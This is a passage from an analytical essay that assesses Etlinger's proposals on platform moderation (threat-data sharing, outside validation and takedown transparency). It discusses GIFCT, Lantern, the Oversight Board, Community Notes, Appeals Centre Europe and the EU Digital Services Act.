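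The duty to shareholders is also less strict than it sounds. American courts generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and a board could easily argue that a safer service keeps users and advertisers in the long run. At Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes in 2019 through a special class of shares, and Haggart describes the company as accountable to him alone. Other shareholders couldn't force him to pursue growth, which weakens Etlinger's argument, though they also couldn't force him to stop pursuing it.

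Quarterly earnings are not the only reason platforms leave dangerous posts up. 8chan had no public shareholders, and its owner resisted moderation on principle. Donovan writes of the site, "The more heinous the content, the more it circulates." But 8chan was a small forum with its own culture, so it can't show what Facebook would do without shareholders.

Pressure from its suppliers finally hurt 8chan. Two days after the El Paso shooting, Cloudflare, which had protected the site against attacks that flood it with fake traffic, ended its service. The company that registered 8chan's web address also cut ties. Cloudflare had resisted activists for years, and its chief executive said it lacked the political legitimacy to decide which content was good or bad. Donovan thought such corporate refusal was the only option at the time, but not one to rely on. It would do little against Facebook or YouTube,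 whose owners run much of their own infrastructure.

Users could pressure a large platform by leaving, but they would leave their friends behind. Drezner argues that a social network becomes more useful as more people join it, which tends to produce a few giants. This is a bit too simple, since one of the giants he lists, TikTok, grew up in a market that Facebook already dominated. He argues more convincingly that the giants have political advantages. They can afford long fights against regulation, know more about their systems than legislators do, and can pay much better than governments for people who understand the technology. The economic problem therefore makes the problem of common rules worse, a connection that Etlinger could have used.

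A stronger economic explanation is that ranking posts for engagement does harm by itself. Suppose a platform orders posts by how likely people are to comment. If 2% of the people who see a careful summary of a new immigration law are likely to comment, and 6% of those who see a post insulting immigrants are, the program puts the insult first. If a million people see each post, the insult gets about 60,000 comments and the summary about 20,000, and a program that treats comments as a sign of quality will then widen the gap. This happens without anyone using bots or tricking the software, and if the insult stays just within the rules, moderators have no reason to act against it.

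How much this matters depends on facts that the example assumes. Hostile posts may not draw more comments from most people, and someone who follows hostile accounts will also see their posts in a chronological feed. The audit described earlier compares the contents of X's two feeds, which can show what the ranked feed promotes but not whether the difference makes people angrier or keeps them on the site longer. To find that out, researchers need to assign people to different feeds at random and follow what happens to them.

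If such posts do keep people on the site, Etlinger's argument about shareholders applies much better to ranking than to takedowns. Removing prohibited posts affects a tiny share of what people see, but changing the ranking affects every feed, and investors could see the result in the next quarter's figures.

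## What did she propose, and what became of each idea?

Etlinger offered three ideas, on threat data, outside validation and takedowns, for discussion rather than as a detailed programme. She gives outside validation only two sentences. Companies and lawmakers have since built versions of all three, though there is no sign that they took the ideas from her.

### Sharing data about threats

Etlinger's example of a threat is a burst of activity on Twitter by similarly named accounts in one region. It may be the start of a campaign that is also under way on Facebook, but each company sees only its own part. Competitors don't trust each other enough to share what they find, and Riley pointed out that sharing also carries legal risks, because an account's email address is personal data and rivals that agree on whom to exclude can look like a cartel.

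Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube already had one sharing scheme, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which they founded in 2017. It ran a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist files. Etlinger doesn't mention GIFCT, but the historian Heidi Tworek does in the same collection. Tworek complains that outsiders couldn't learn how it defined terrorism or whether companies could dispute each other's entries.

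To make a simple image hash, a program shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and writes a 1 for each square that is lighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Nobody can rebuild the picture from these 64 digits. If someone saves the picture again at lower quality, perhaps three digits change, whereas an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. A platform could treat two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in fewer than, say, six digits. Companies use more elaborate hashes, but the principle is similar.

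According to GIFCT (2025), a member company that finds a terrorist video computes its hash, labels it and adds it to the database. Other members can compare the hash with files on their own services. If they find a match, they decide what to do under their own rules, and matching files aren't removed automatically. The company doesn't share the video or any information about the person who uploaded it, which avoids most of the privacy problem.

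The database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, covering roughly 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. GIFCT then had 33 members. Seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, and GIFCT's *2025* (2025) puts the total at nearly 40. Members can also trigger a joint response when, for example, an attacker livestreams a shooting. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) records 14 such responses in 2025, up from seven the year before.

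Hashes work well for finding copies of a file, but a match doesn't show why someone posted it. A recruiter and a human rights group can upload the same clip. About three-quarters of the behaviour labels in the database are for glorifying terrorism, which depends heavily on who is posting and what they say about the clip. Members can record whether they agree with an entry. They nearly always agreed when they did, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes.

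Sharing information about accounts is closer to what Etlinger had in mind. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works on child safety, launched its Lantern programme to help companies share such information in cases of child sexual exploitation. Companies share "signals", which can be web links, hashes, keywords or account details such as a username. A company that receives an account signal still has to work out whether the same person uses its service and has broken its rules there.

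The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case that began with a police request to Meta about an abuse network. Meta investigated and shared what it found. The payments company Block then identified 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material, and Microsoft acted against several Xbox accounts. Police made multiple arrests. Block would have had difficulty linking the payments to abuse material without Meta's information.

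By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled in Lantern. They shared 983,602 signals that year, but only 6,941, or 0.7%, were account information. Companies reported acting against 31,504 accounts as a result, compared with 102,082 in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. Reporting is voluntary and companies keep changing how they count, which may explain part of the fall. But the Tech Coalition also acknowledges a decline in account signals and wants to reverse it.

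The Lantern programme suggests that Riley's legal worries were manageable, at least in a narrow field. Participants sign a legal agreement and may share a signal only if doing so is legal, necessary and proportionate. But BSR, a consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, warned that publicity about it could attract governments that want to force companies to hand over user information.

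Neither programme was built for the political campaigns Etlinger was writing about. Child abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and GIFCT tries to limit itself to content its members strongly agree on. A political campaign may consist entirely of legal posts, some of them true, and similarly named accounts may belong to real supporters of a cause. If one company mistook a protest movement for a foreign operation and shared the protesters' details, several platforms might silence them at once. Companies can still publish what they find, as Meta does in its threat reports, but rivals then learn of a campaign only after the investigation ends.

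### Letting outsiders judge content

Etlinger's second idea was to have a non-partisan industry association or a government body "validate" content. She doesn't say whether this means checking that posts are true or that they follow the rules, which are very different jobs.

A government validator would have a conflict of interest because many of the posts it judged would be about the government. In the United States, the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent it from ordering the removal of lawful posts. An industry association would avoid these problems but depend on the companies for money. Either body could only hear appeals, check samples or give advice because, according to Meta, people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every quarter.

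Two other essays in the collection propose a more modest idea, a "social media council". Docquir describes ARTICLE 19's plan for a voluntary body of companies, civil society groups and others that would apply international human rights standards, either by deciding individual complaints or by giving only general guidance. He also saw it as a buffer between the state and the companies. Tworek wanted regular meetings that included the people most affected by moderation, and thought governments might back a council's decisions with fines. In both versions the platforms would keep moderating and the council would hold them to account, which is much more practical than handing over all moderation.

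Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, has some of these features but covers only one company. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations on wider policy are not, according to the newspaper Dawn. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. Meta says it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. That figure is generous because it includes recommendations Meta has only agreed to explore. In 2019, Tworek worried that a board of 40 people would lose much of the context in cases from around the world and might decide them too late to help anyone in danger.

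The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to take disputes to certified bodies outside the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) divides its decisions as follows.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |
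| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |

The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review. The figure was 52% for posts that platforms had removed and 63% for posts they had left up. Including default decisions would raise the overall figure to 88%, but that figure would mostly reflect how often platforms failed to send the material.

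People mainly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so even the 59% figure doesn't measure the error rate of moderation as a whole, and it is compatible with Meta's estimate that about nine in ten of its removals are correct. The Centre reviewed only 341 removals from Facebook in the whole year, far fewer than the number of mistakes Meta reports. Decisions took 65 days on average, the platforms don't have to follow them, and they don't consistently tell the Centre whether they did.

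### From fact-checkers to Community Notes

If validating content means checking whether it is true, fact-checkers came closest to doing it. Meta partnered with news organisations and fact-checking groups, including Reuters, but announced in January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. Its replacement, Community Notes, lets users write short notes that add context to a post.

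Meta publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it useful. A note stays hidden if 40 left-leaning users approve of it and every right-leaning user rejects it, but it has a much better chance with 15 supporters on each side. This makes it harder for one side to vote its opinions onto the other's posts, and no government or professional body decides what is true. However, a correct note can fail because the subject divides people, and the post spreads while the note waits for enough ratings.

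Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026, Meta's system had more than 1.4 million contributors but only a little over 50,000 published notes. That is about 90 a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On X's similar system, only around 10% of submitted notes get published. Published notes can still reach a large audience. Meta said that more than 200 million people in the United States saw one in July.

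The missing notes matter more if they are the ones readers most needed. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. That is a narrow benchmark, since users may have added notes to false posts that the website ignored, but 3% is very low. The think tank Demos studied X's notes during Britain's riots in summer 2024. According to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*, it concluded that the notes had failed to mitigate the false information fuelling the crisis, partly because users mostly couldn't see them at the time.

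When Meta asked about expanding Community Notes abroad, the Oversight Board took no position on whether expansion was wise. Its *Community Notes Policy Advisory Opinion* accepts that notes could improve discussion if they are fast, numerous and protected against manipulation, but warns of serious risks under repressive governments, in some elections and during conflicts, and of organised disinformation networks abusing the system. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checking alongside them.

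Meta still uses some outside judgement. Its *Community Notes PAO* says that the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes, and that trusted third parties still help find it. Users add most of the context to posts.

### Is behaviour easier to judge?

Etlinger wanted outside validation partly so that platforms could focus on account behaviour, which she called "less subjective and more tractable than content". Her claim has some merit, since an investigator who sees 200 accounts post the same sentence within a minute can suspect coordination without deciding whether the sentence is true.

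Meta's recent investigations partly support her. In one Iranian network, accounts posing as experts, such as political scientists, wrote posts critical of Israel and American foreign policy, and other accounts spread them. Many real people hold similar views, so moderators could hardly have removed the posts for their opinions alone. Meta had a better reason to act because the identities were false and the accounts divided the work between them. Meta says it removed the network before it had built a real audience.

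But the signs of coordination are getting easier to hide. Meta also found a Pakistani network that used AI to pick targets, write in several languages and make photorealistic videos. If a program can write a different message for each account, investigators can't rely on copied text and have to look for other links, such as shared devices or payments, which may be on another company's service. Fake accounts also remain common in politics. DRI, a group that monitors elections online, still finds accounts that impersonate political actors and misrepresent their support.

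Assessing behaviour also requires judgement. A trade union may ask 10,000 members to post the same message on the same morning, and some of them may create accounts to do it. They are coordinating without deceiving anyone. An investigator has to find out who is behind the accounts and whether they are pretending to be someone else, which often takes more work than reading the posts.

Outsiders also find it much harder to check decisions about accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts, most of which had been suspended under the platforms' account policies, but had reviewed fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. The centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they usually can't or won't provide it, and sometimes send the text of the user's profile instead. A single post would often be the wrong evidence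 anyway, because one message from a coordinated network can look ordinary.

The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it did review, a lower rate than for posts. That fits Etlinger's claim, but the sample is small, and reviewers who look at a post are still judging content. Her division of labour would therefore leave platforms in charge of the decisions that are hardest for outsiders to examine. The Oversight Board has begun to look at the problem. In a 2026 case about a user who had threatened a journalist, it raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

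### Judging takedowns in context

Etlinger's third idea has held up best. With the "Napalm Girl" dispute in mind, she argued that people should ask five questions about a takedown instead of treating it as an isolated outrage. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms that remove a post or suspend an account to give the user a statement of reasons, which covers most of her questions.

| Etlinger's question | What the DSA requires |
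|---|---|
| Why did the platform remove it? | The facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether someone reported the post |
| Did software or a person decide? | Whether the platform used automation to find the post or make the decision |
| Under which policy? | The law or the clause in the platform's terms, and why it applies |
| How quickly? | Nothing in the individual statement, though platforms must publish median times for acting on reports |
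| How can the user appeal? | The platform's own complaints system, outside dispute bodies and the courts |

All but the smallest online platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to compare, for instance, how often companies say they rely on software. But the companies fill in the entries themselves and don't include the posts, so nobody can tell from an entry whether the removal was right.

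Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude photo even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. A statement explaining the removal could have accurately named the nudity policy, the use of software and the way to appeal, but the decision would still have been wrong. The photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe in December 2025. The Centre reviewed the photo and recommended restoring it for adults only, and Meta put it back in March 2026.

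Totals also need context, because a fall doesn't necessarily mean that governments everywhere are asking for less censorship. Meta restricted over 35 million items under local laws in the first half of 2025 and over 27 million in the second. It attributes the fall mainly to a small reduction in automated blocking in Indonesia.

Etlinger also wanted to judge a company's commitment over time by its processes, policies, resources and transparency. The DSA does some of this by requiring the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. A regulator could use those figures to spot a company that carries millions of posts in Lithuanian or Maltese but has hardly any moderators who can read them.

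The legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who in 2019 welcomed Facebook's plan for an oversight board as a step in the right direction, has since made a fuller case for judging moderation as a system. She argues that reviewing posts one at a time reveals little about the choices that affect millions of them, such as how a company designs its software and organises its staff, and that regulators should examine those choices directly. Unlike Etlinger, who starts with a disputed takedown and asks what led to it, Douek would examine the company's systems even if nobody had complained.

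Douek's approach is better at finding mistakes that users never notice or don't bother to appeal. But a regulator still needs to look at actual posts, because a company with impressive procedures can still make bad decisions. Individual appeals also do more than produce evidence for regulators. The photographer would want the Czech photograph restored even if it were only one error in an audit's large sample.
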